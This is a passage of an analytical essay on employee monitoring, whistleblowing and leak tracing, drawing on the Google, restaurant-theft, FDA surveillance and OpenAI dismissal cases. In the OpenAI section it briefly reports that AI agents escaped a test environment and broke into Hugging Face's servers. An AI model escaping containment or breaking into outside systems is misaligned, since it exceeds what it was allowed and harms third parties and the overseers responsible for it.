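Google's staff were hiding their words from regulators and litigants, not from their employer. 404 Media's *Here's 22 Examples of Google Employees Trying to Avoid Creating Evidence* includes an exchange in which one employee asked whether their chats were "discoverable" and a colleague replied that they should turn history off. Managers often took part in these chats.

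So the case can't show how people write when they fear their own employer. It may overstate how much they would change, because Google ran courses on careful writing for years, and no employer teaches its staff to evade its own monitoring. Some Google employees also thought that deleting chats made them more honest with each other. "We have history off so that we can speak (more) freely", one wrote. A firm that deletes chats may therefore get more honest discussion but keep less of it on record.

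The way the habit spread carries over to keyword monitoring. Google employees corrected colleagues who forgot to include a lawyer or left chat history on. The missing records were a problem for Google as well as for the courts. One employee asked to keep history on because they needed "to keep some info for memory purposes". A colleague refused because a chat with history on was discoverable in litigation.

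A keyword monitor searching Google's email for "market share" would have found fewer matches after the training, regardless of how the company was treating its competitors. When staff fear the employer itself, managers could lose more information than Google's did, because Google's managers could always ask in person and expect a straight answer.

### Monitoring that cut theft

Monitoring can also reduce misconduct and leave a more accurate record. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied 392 American restaurants from five chains that installed software to catch waiters stealing. A waiter might take cash for a drink, then cancel the sale in the till system and keep the money. The software looked for six such tricks and sent managers a weekly report naming the waiters involved.

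The vendor's installation team moved around the country on its own schedule, so the timing didn't depend on a restaurant's recent results or its staff's honesty. This let Pierce and colleagues compare restaurants that already had the software with restaurants still waiting for it.

| Per restaurant, per week | Change after the software arrived |
|---|---|
| Theft that the software could identify | Down $24, or 22% |
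| Drink sales | Up $927, or about 10.5% |
| Total revenue | Up $2,975, or about 7% |

The theft figure covers only the tricks the software recognised, so waiters may have switched to others. Switching alone wouldn't have raised revenue, though, and revenue rose by more than 120 times the measured fall in theft. Pierce and colleagues suggest two reasons. Waiters may have sold more and served customers better to earn back in tips what they could no longer steal, and tips did rise slightly as a share of the bill. Or the software may have stopped a great deal of theft it couldn't identify.

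Most of the improvement came from existing staff. Among the same waiters followed over time, theft per hour fell by as much as it did across whole restaurants. Waiters with a record of theft were more likely to leave, but they rarely left in the two weeks after a report, so managers probably weren't firing them. In the published version (2015), Pierce and colleagues conclude that misconduct depends on how managers run a workplace as well as on individual morals.

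This is strong evidence that monitoring can make people more honest, and it comes from real workplaces. But a till record differs from a message, because a waiter can't reword a cancelled sale, while a buyer can describe a kickback in many ways or not mention it at all. The software also reported only thefts "so obvious as to be indefensible", so an honest waiter had little to fear from it, whereas the lexicon in the invented firm flagged about 170 innocent messages for every one that mattered. Waiters also had a legitimate way to earn back the money, while a nurse gains nothing from writing "understaffed" more often.

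The currency-rigging cases are better evidence for keeping messages than for scanning them. Regulators could prove what the dealers had done because the banks still had the chats. If the banks had deleted chats after 24 hours, as Google did, much of that proof would have been lost. But those dealers had little reason to expect anyone to read their chats. If a bank starts reading its chats closely, it may catch the next group sooner, or dealers may switch to code names or their own phones and leave less evidence in the archive.

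### Monitoring that weakened responsibility

*Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) described two studies in which monitored workers were substantially more likely to break rules. The rule-breaking included stealing equipment, working slowly on purpose and cheating on a test.

Thiel and colleagues explain this effect through agency, the sense of being in charge of one's own conduct. A warehouse worker whom nobody watches leaves the company's drill on the shelf, partly because taking it would make them a thief in their own eyes. With a camera over the shelf, preventing theft starts to feel like the camera's job, so the worker feels less responsible for the drill and less guilty if they take it. The researchers think people don't notice this shift. Their academic paper, *Stripped of agency*, connects it with moral disengagement, the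 psychologists' term for switching off one's own standards. A sense that the employer is fair weakens the effect, according to Tech Newsday's *Surveillance In The Workplace Can Be Counterproductive, Study Shows* (2022).

Thiel told BRINK, a business news site, that monitoring and misconduct were strongly correlated. That could be because misconduct leads to monitoring, since employers may watch staff more closely where there is already trouble. The test that people could cheat on is better evidence that monitoring causes misconduct, but its stakes are far lower than those of a job.

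The restaurant results don't necessarily contradict this. Pierce and colleagues counted thefts that the software was looking for, while Thiel and colleagues counted rule-breaking of many kinds. Someone could stop doing what the monitor catches and become lazier about everything else. The waiters evidently didn't become lazier, since existing staff sold about $2 more an hour, but unlike most people who write office email, they lived on tips.

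Neither study measured whether staff told their managers the truth. If Thiel and colleagues are right about responsibility, monitoring could affect reporting too, though this is a guess that nobody has tested. A nurse who knows that software reads every message might assume that managers already know about a staff shortage and not mention it. This wouldn't be a chilling effect, because the nurse isn't afraid, but the managers would be just as uninformed.

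### How bad news softens on the way up

People soften bad news even when no software reads it, and a little softening matters more when several people pass the message along. In this invented example, an engineer tested ten brackets at normal load, four cracked, and the product ships in three weeks. The table shows the news as it passes through three levels of management.

| Who writes | To whom | Message | What drops out |
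|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Team lead | "We saw some cracking in tests and may want to revisit the margins." | Four in ten, and the advice not to ship |
| Team lead | Department head | "Testing has raised questions about margins, which the team is looking into." | That any bracket cracked |
| Department head | Director | "Bracket testing is nearly done, with some minor follow-up." | That there is an open question about safety |

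Nobody in the chain has lied. Each manager passed on a fair summary of a slightly mild message, and made it slightly milder.

For example, the engineer might think there is a 40% chance that the brackets will fail in use. If each message halves the perceived risk, the team lead thinks it is 20%, the department head 10% and the director 5%. Delaying to fix the bracket costs $800,000 and a failure costs $10 million, so delay is cheaper whenever the risk is above 8%. The director therefore ships, which costs $4 million on average if the engineer is right.

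Monitoring can change the decision even if it causes only one of the three halvings. For example, the engineer might have avoided the word "unsafe" for fear of raising an alert. In that case, without monitoring, the director would have perceived a 10% risk and delayed the product.

When some teams soften bad news, senior managers first lose the ability to tell serious problems from trivial ones. A director could correct for the softening by multiplying every reported risk by eight, but only if every team softened its news by the same amount. Some teams write plainly, so a message that suggests a 5% risk may come from a blunt engineer with a 5% problem or a cautious one with a 40% problem. If the director faces one of each and can't tell them apart, the safest course is to delay both products, at a cost of $1.6 million. With plain reports, the director could delay only the dangerous one, for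 an average total cost of $1.3 million, including the small risk on the other.

The test results still exist, and a director who asks how many brackets cracked will be told, but the phrase "minor follow-up" gives the director no reason to ask.

### What a model's summary can bring back

Some employers now use language models to read staff messages and summarise how people feel about a subject. In the bracket case, this could help a lot. A model that reads the engineer's email skips two levels of management, so the director would see a 20% risk instead of 5% and delay the product. The model might also find a clerk's email ordering new welds, or a tester asking for more brackets. The clerk and tester had no bad news to soften, so the director might learn more from their routine messages than from the engineer's careful one.

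But the engineer softened the news before writing, so no summary of that email can recover the difference between 20% and 40%. The mild sentence could also be lost when it is condensed with thousands of others. Once engineers know that the director's software reads their email, they may write to the team lead as cautiously as the department head writes to the director, which would eliminate the gain.

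A summary also depends on who writes. Suppose 100 people work on a product, and 30 think it is unsafe while 70 think it is fine. Forty-two of the 70 say so in messages, because good news is easy to write, but only six of the 30 voice their concern. A model that read all 48 messages correctly would report that about 12% of those who mentioned the product were worried, when the true share among staff is 30%. If a new monitor then frightened three of the six into silence, the figure would drop to about 7%. The summary would show concern nearly halving because people had become more afraid to voice it.

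Even an accurate summary of messages covers only what people were willing to write. A survey run by the employer has the same weakness. A better check is a record that doesn't depend on what employees choose to say, such as a hospital's staff rosters. If the rosters show that 40 shifts were short-staffed last month and messages mention only 12 of them, managers learn about the other 28 and can roughly estimate how much the summary misses, without having to find out who kept quiet.

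## Whistleblowing under monitoring

A company buyer who finds proof of kickbacks might email the invoices to a regulator, while another buyer might email the same invoices to a rival firm in the hope of a job. The first email may be a protected disclosure, a report of wrongdoing for which the law bars retaliation, while the second is theft. A monitor that looks for invoices leaving the company would flag both, and many employers would call both leaks.

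### The same file, different recipients

Whether the law protects a disclosure depends mostly on who receives it and what the sender believes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews new medical devices, shows how fine the distinctions can be. Manufacturers send it confidential applications, and a scientist there may come to think that a device is dangerous. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Food and Drug Administration’s Computer Monitoring of Certain Employees* (2014) includes a summary of the relevant law. (HHS is the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent.) Suppose the scientist reasonably believes that an application shows a specific danger to patients, and emails it to one of these recipients:

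| Recipient | Legal position |
|---|---|
| A member of Congress | Protected, and the drug law's ban on revealing trade secrets doesn't apply |
| The inspector general | Protected |
| A newspaper | Possibly protected, but the trade-secret ban applies |
| A rival manufacturer | Very unlikely to be protected, and possibly a crime |

A lexicon that includes the device's name would flag all four emails. A language model would understand the application better, but the application means the same thing whoever receives it. Checking the address would distinguish the email to Congress from the one to the rival, but it wouldn't settle the newspaper case, which depends on whether a statute forbids releasing that information. The scientist's belief may not appear in the message.

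A monitor's accuracy statistics don't show how many whistleblowers it exposes. Suppose that in one year 20 people at a firm send confidential files to outsiders for gain, and five send them to a regulator to report wrongdoing. A monitor that catches 80% of each group raises 20 alerts. The firm would count all 20 as correct because confidential files did leave, but four of the alerts expose a whistleblower.

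### What a monitor sees before the report

Most whistleblowers take several other steps before they report anything outside their organization. The table follows the buyer through five stages and compares a keyword list with a language model that reads every message.

| Stage | What the buyer does | Lexicon | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Opens one supplier's invoices repeatedly | Nothing | Nothing, unless it also reads file records |
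| Confiding | Asks a colleague, "Do these totals look right to you?" | Nothing | A suspicion, and the names of two people who share it |
| Gathering documents | Emails copies of the invoices to a personal account | A possible data theft | A possible data theft or a coming complaint |
| Reporting inside | Tells the compliance team that a manager takes kickbacks | The word "kickbacks" | The complaint and the accused manager's name |
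| Reporting outside | Emails a regulator from work | Listed words going to an outside address | The complaint and who received it |

The model's advantage over the lexicon is largest when the buyer confides in a colleague. People who are unsure tend to ask questions rather than make accusations, so they use few listed words. The buyer also has the least legal protection at this stage, because most whistleblower laws protect people who have made a report. A model could therefore identify the buyer as a likely whistleblower before the buyer has decided to report anything.

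An employer that tried to predict whistleblowing from employees' messages would often be wrong. If 100 people in a year ask a colleague whether some figures look right, perhaps two will later report anything. An employer that watched all 100 more closely would be monitoring about 98 people for doing their jobs carefully.

A buyer who gathers documents to report kickbacks looks almost identical to an employee stealing data. The employer has a legitimate reason to investigate, since most firms couldn't protect client data if staff could forward it freely. But if alerts about the purchasing department go to the manager who runs it, the buyer's evidence may reach the person taking the kickbacks.

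### Five scientists at the FDA

The FDA case is the best-documented example of an employer monitoring whistleblowers, and it began with a leak of company data. From 2007, scientists in the agency's device centre complained that managers were approving unsafe devices for detecting cancer. They took their concerns to Congress and the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that protects federal whistleblowers. In March 2010 the New York Times described internal documents about a General Electric (GE) application to use CT scans for colon cancer screening. On 16 April, GE's lawyers wrote to the FDA alleging that the centre had broken the law by letting confidential material reach the press, and asked for an investigation.

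Managers suspected Robert Smith, a medical officer whom the article quoted. An audit the previous October had also found that Smith was the only person to open certain leaked files without a valid reason. The HHS Office of Inspector General considered the agency's concern reasonable.

On 22 April, a contractor remotely installed a program called Spector on Smith's laptop. It recorded every keystroke and took a screenshot every five seconds, according to *Limitless Surveillance at the FDA* (2014), a House Oversight Committee staff report for Representative Darrell Issa and Senator Charles Grassley. At that rate, it would have taken nearly 58,000 screenshots over ten eight-hour days.

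Ruth McKee, the centre's executive officer, gave the contractor a page of search terms. It listed "colonography" and the letter K followed by numbers, which is how the agency labels such applications. It also named six colleagues whose reports managers suspected Smith of ghostwriting. Four of the six later came under monitoring, one in May and three in June.

In an ordinary keyword monitor, the keyword list limits what a reviewer sees. Here the program collected everything, and contractors searched the screenshots for the listed terms. The screenshots included private Gmail and Yahoo messages, drafts of whistleblower complaints with notes in the margins, and messages to Congress, the Office of Special Counsel and the scientists' own lawyers. One contractor recovered deleted files from a scientist's personal memory stick.

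Joseph Hoofnagle, the contractor who installed the software, told the committee's staff that no one at the FDA had mentioned limits for any of those groups. In June, his team sent managers a report that listed a member of Congress and congressional aides as "ancillary" actors. McKee, who had chosen the search terms, testified that she "thought monitoring was fair game".

The agency hadn't asked its lawyers about the monitoring before it began. A staff lawyer drafted a memo on some of the legal issues, but nobody finished it, and the latest version is dated 8 July, eleven weeks after the monitoring started. Every employee clicked past a log-on banner that denied any right to privacy, so laws that require only a notice would not have prevented the monitoring.

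The inspector general found no evidence that the FDA had set out to capture messages to Congress, while the committee's staff concluded that capturing them was unlawful. Both could be right, because a program that photographs the whole screen can capture such messages without targeting anyone. Neither source was entirely detached. Grassley's aides were among the people whose messages the FDA had captured, and the inspector general works within the same department as the FDA. The inspector general also couldn't interview the scientists, whose lawyer didn't respond.

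### What the FDA got for it

The monitoring collected about 80,000 documents but never identified who had given information to the newspapers. Jeffrey Shuren, the centre's director, didn't recall finding proof that Smith had given the press confidential information.

It did show that some of the scientists had emailed apparently confidential files to a former FDA colleague, and in 2011 the centre sent four apology letters to companies whose information an employee had disclosed by email. But those emails dated from July or August 2010, months after GE complained.

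One reason is that the agency was investigating a past leak by recording future activity. A contractor testified that his team could have searched old emails on the FDA's servers, but nobody did. Another contractor told the inspector general that such searches rarely help because people send leaked material from personal accounts. Both may be right, but searching old emails would have been far narrower than recording everything the employees did from then on.

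People often tell this story as one of a single lost contract. The inspector general listed actions against four of the five scientists:

- Smith went on administrative leave on 7 July 2010, and his appointment expired at the end of that month.
- The agency didn't renew a second scientist's appointment in November 2010.
- It notified a third in December 2010 that it would remove her, then reappointed her temporarily from 2012 to 2013.
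- The fourth, an officer in the Public Health Service's Commissioned Corps, lost that post in October 2011.

The fifth still worked there in 2014.

It isn't certain that Smith lost the job because of the monitoring. Shuren testified that Smith's managers had wanted to end the contract two years earlier, and that the Commissioner's office had made them renew it. He called the atmosphere around Smith "toxic" and said other staff felt intimidated about speaking up. The inspector general, however, described the leave and the lost appointments as results of what the monitoring had found. When managers already want someone gone and then gain access to that person's private messages, it is almost impossible to tell whether the earlier wish or the messages mattered more.

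In May 2012, a contractor whom the government had hired to print the surveillance records put about 80,000 pages on a public website, where they stayed for six days. The pages included the scientists' messages to Congress and their lawyers. They also included company secrets, even though the investigation had begun because GE's confidential information had reached a newspaper.

### Tracing a leak with a language model

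At the FDA, people had to look through the screenshots. A language model can search a company's entire archive for the source of a story, and OpenAI reportedly has such a system. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarises a report by The Information, a technology news site, which cited one person familiar with the matter. According to that report, the security team pastes a news article into a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents, Slack messages and email. The system finds files and channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. It isn't clear whether OpenAI has ever caught anyone this way. A single unnamed source is thin evidence, though such a system would not be technically difficult to build.

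An employer can narrow down who leaked to a journalist by comparing lists of who could open each leaked document, even without finding a message between them. In a company of 5,000 people, for example, one article might draw on a document that 200 people could open, and a second on a document that 250 could open. If the lists were unrelated, only about ten people would be on both. A third article, based on a document that 500 could open, would leave about one.

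But access lists are usually related. The company's safety researchers might be able to open all three documents for their work, so perhaps 30 innocent people would be on every list. The real source might be someone who heard the news over lunch and is on none of them. The model's list of suspects would then be mostly people whose job is to worry about what the company is doing, and who are likely to raise concerns through proper channels.

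A model that can read a company's message archive could help identify who wrote an anonymous complaint. Suppose a buyer sends the compliance team an unsigned note about one supplier's invoices, which 12 people can open. If the buyer is the only one of them who has asked a colleague whether the totals looked right, the model could narrow the 12 to one in seconds.

Senior managers sometimes want to know who wrote such notes. Jes Staley, when chief executive of Barclays, tried to have the bank's security team find the author of an anonymous letter about someone the bank had hired, but the team failed. In 2018 British regulators fined Staley about £640,000 for the attempt.

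### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). In July, OpenAI had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to examine it independently.

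The two sides agree on very little. The three, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, denied being the source of a September article in The Information about the company's newest models. They pointed out that the article had undermined their own work. Each also described a different dispute:

- Korbak was told in person, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted by Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.
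- Wang was told that she had opened an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable, and said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

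OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it hasn't published specifics. It says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, ABC News, 2026). An employer may have good legal reasons to keep such details private. OpenAI also had a recent reason to worry about secrets, since police had arrested one of its engineers, who was accused of bugging an executive meeting room (*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, Free Press Journal, 2026).

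According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI reportedly checked the three's personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. The three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside. Neither side can use any messages that have disappeared to show whether the three shared confidential information.

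No public evidence links these dismissals to the leak-tracing version of ChatGPT. The reported evidence came from phones and an inbox, and none of the accounts mentions the tool. Readers and OpenAI's staff may still connect the two.

The three also claimed that the dismissals had chilled open disagreement inside the company. "If conduct that was considered normal last month now constitutes grounds for sudden dismissal," they wrote, everyone has to guess what is allowed. Schauer makes the same argument about vague laws, and it holds even if OpenAI had excellent reasons. Staff who don't know those reasons can't tell which conduct led to the dismissals, so the cautious ones will avoid all of it, including conversations with outside evaluators that the company says it wants.

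Still, the claim is a prediction by people who had already left and have a stake in the dispute. Nobody has published a measure of what OpenAI's staff write or say now compared with September. At the end of October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent the company 11 sets of questions, including whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. A truthful answer would help, but it would not cover people who decided against speaking up.

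### What the law covers

Whistleblower laws mostly deal with what an employer does to someone after a report. Many people are most afraid of being identified, which happens earlier. Five sets of rules treat identification quite differently.

The Whistleblower Protection Act covers most US federal employees. It bars agencies from taking a "personnel action" against someone because of a protected disclosure. The HHS Office of Inspector General interprets that term to include targeting an employee for computer surveillance. So an agency that monitors a scientist for writing to Congress may break the law before it punishes anyone. It probably doesn't break the law if it monitors all staff for data theft and happens to catch the letter, unless it then acts on the letter. After the FDA case, the Office of Special Counsel warned agencies that monitoring "specifically designed" to target disclosures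 to it or to inspectors general was highly problematic. That wording leaves out monitoring that captures disclosures by accident, which is what the FDA said had happened.

SEC Rule 21F-17, which applies to private companies, bars anyone from taking any action to impede a person from communicating directly with the SEC's staff about a possible breach of securities law. The SEC has mostly used it against confidentiality agreements. Its wording could also cover a monitor that an employer sets up to flag emails to the SEC, since employees who knew about it would stop sending them. It is much less clear whether a general monitor impedes anyone. Protection from retaliation comes from other laws. The Supreme Court decided in 2018 that the Dodd-Frank Act protects only employees who have reported to the SEC itself. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also covers people who reported only to a supervisor at a listed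 company.

**The National Labor Relations Act** protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. Unusually, it restricts surveillance itself. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, has long held that an employer interferes with these rights by spying on joint activity, or even by giving the impression that it does. Two nurses who plan a complaint together about short-staffed shifts are probably covered, but a buyer who reports kickbacks alone probably isn't. Supervisors aren't covered either. In 2022 the Board's general counsel urged it to presume monitoring unlawful if, taken as a whole, it would tend to stop a reasonable employee from using these rights. A successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025.

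**The EU Whistleblower Directive** does the most to protect whistleblowers' identities. Employers with 50 or more workers must run a reporting channel that unauthorised staff can't access. Those handling a report may not reveal who made it, or anything that could identify that person, without their consent, apart from narrow exceptions such as a court case. If the whistleblower then suffers harm at work, the employer must prove that it had another reason for its actions. Since August 2026, the directive has also covered reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. But the duty of confidentiality begins with a report, so it doesn't stop ordinary monitoring of what the whistleblower wrote to a colleague a month earlier.

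California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents at the largest AI developers. They may report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the Act, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to fix the problem. The biggest companies must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response.

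| Law | Restricts watching or identifying? | Restricts retaliation? |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act | Only if a disclosure prompted the monitoring | Yes |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Possibly, if monitoring deters contact with the SEC | Through other laws |
| National Labor Relations Act | Yes, for employees acting together | Yes |
| EU directive | Yes, once somebody has reported | Yes |
| California's AI law | Partly, through the anonymous channel | Yes |

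The California list doesn't include outside evaluators or researchers at other organisations. It wouldn't cover a safety warning that an OpenAI employee gave to METR, even though OpenAI had invited METR in. So a company can encourage staff to talk to outside experts without the law protecting them when they do. The three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with such groups. A written rule would help, though the company could change it.

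### Four safeguards

An employer that wants to catch thieves without exposing whistleblowers can limit its monitoring in several ways, each of which protects some stages of a disclosure better than others.

The simplest safeguard is to have the monitor drop any message to a regulator, an inspector general or a legislator without storing it. The House Oversight Committee recommended filtering out protected messages this way. The FDA's software could not have done this because it could only capture the whole screen, so an employer has to decide on the filter before buying the monitor. The filter also protects only the final stage of whistleblowing, when the employee writes to an official. A dishonest employee could copy in a regulator to get a stolen file past the monitor, much as some Google staff copied in lawyers to keep emails out of court. Exempting only messages that go to no one else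 would prevent most of this abuse.

Messages to personal lawyers are harder to exempt from monitoring because nobody can list every lawyer's address. A language model could recognise a request for legal advice, but only by reading the message. If the system then records "skipped, legal advice" next to the employee's name, a manager who sees that entry learns nearly as much as from reading the message.

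Independent reviewers would protect more of the stages, but they would offer little protection without the power to stop the monitoring. At the FDA, the scientists were complaining about managers in the device centre, where someone chose the search terms and another official reviewed the results. The FDA's investigators referred GE's allegations to the inspector general on 14 May 2010. Four days later, the inspector general's office declined the case, noting that the disclosures raised whistleblower issues. The monitoring went on for another 17 months, because that office had no power to stop it and the managers took the reply as a reason to collect more evidence.

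An independent reviewer could instead hold the names. Suppose alerts about confidential files go to an outside firm, which tells the company that a file has left but names the sender only if it finds no sign of a protected disclosure. In the earlier example, if the reviewers judged every case correctly, the company would learn the names of the 16 thieves but not those of the four whistleblowers. In practice, reviewers will make mistakes. If they misjudged one in ten cases of each kind, they would expose a whistleblower about once every two and a half years and leave one or two thieves a year unidentified. An employer might well accept that, but it should estimate the numbers first.

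Access logs record who searched the archive, for what, and why. The inspector general found no document explaining why the FDA's investigators chose the search terms they used on the scientists' hard drives, and neither the device centre nor the FDA's IT staff could produce the written instructions for the screen monitoring. This made it hard to judge whether the searches were reasonable. A log of questions put to a language model would reveal more than a list of search terms, because "who has doubts about this product?" is hard to justify as a search for thieves. But a log can prevent misuse only if somebody outside the management chain reads it. Logs can also hurt whistleblowers. A record of who had opened certain files first led the FDA to Smith.

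The FDA's 2013 interim policy required any monitoring to be narrow in scope, informed by legal advice, and approved by one of three top officials. The inspector general was satisfied, but the committee's staff objected that protected messages could still be captured and read once a senior official had approved the monitoring. The staff have the better argument, since Shuren had approved the original monitoring without thinking to protect messages to Congress.

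Outside reporting channels matter most where the employer controls all the other information. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. A regulator with its own channel doesn't depend on the company's account. But an outside channel doesn't hide the earlier stages of whistleblowing. The FDA scientists used outside channels from the start, and their messages to Congress still ended up in the agency's files because they wrote some of them on agency computers.

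### Warnings that managers ignored

Monitoring could also help whistleblowers. Many become whistleblowers only after a manager ignores them, and a model that reads staff messages might bring an ignored warning to someone who would act on it. For example, six buyers in different offices might each write a puzzled message about the same supplier and be told not to worry, without knowing about the other five. A model set up to look for unanswered concerns could alert the firm's audit committee that six people have raised the same doubt, without naming them, so none of them would have to gather documents or risk a job.

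Having a model surface warnings helps only if they haven't already reached the people who should act. At the FDA, the scientists had already told managers, then Congress, then a president-elect's staff. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Their answer was that testing needed to be quick to keep the releases on schedule, according to the House Democrats' letter, which Constantin describes and which cited The New York Times.

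It might have helped if the findings had gone to the board instead. Directors who have been warned in writing can't later claim that nobody told them. California's AI law uses this by requiring the biggest developers to share internal safety reports with their officers and directors at least every quarter, excluding anyone a report accuses. A model's findings could go through the same process, but they would need the same exception. If the six buyers' doubts concerned a member of the audit committee, the report would give that member a list of witnesses.

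Leaving out names doesn't always hide people. If each of the buyers' offices has three staff, a summary that mentions a doubt raised in Leeds narrows the source to three people. The employer could report only concerns shared by, say, five or more people, but it would then miss a valid concern about a bracket that only one engineer raised.

An archive can also protect an employee who later faces retaliation. To win a retaliation case, an employee usually has to show that they raised a concern and that the employer knew. A dated message does that, and a search by meaning could find it even if the employee never used a word like "fraud" or "unsafe". The clerk who phoned the accounts department has no such message. But the employer holds the archive, so the message helps only if the employer keeps it and a court or regulator can make the employer hand it over.
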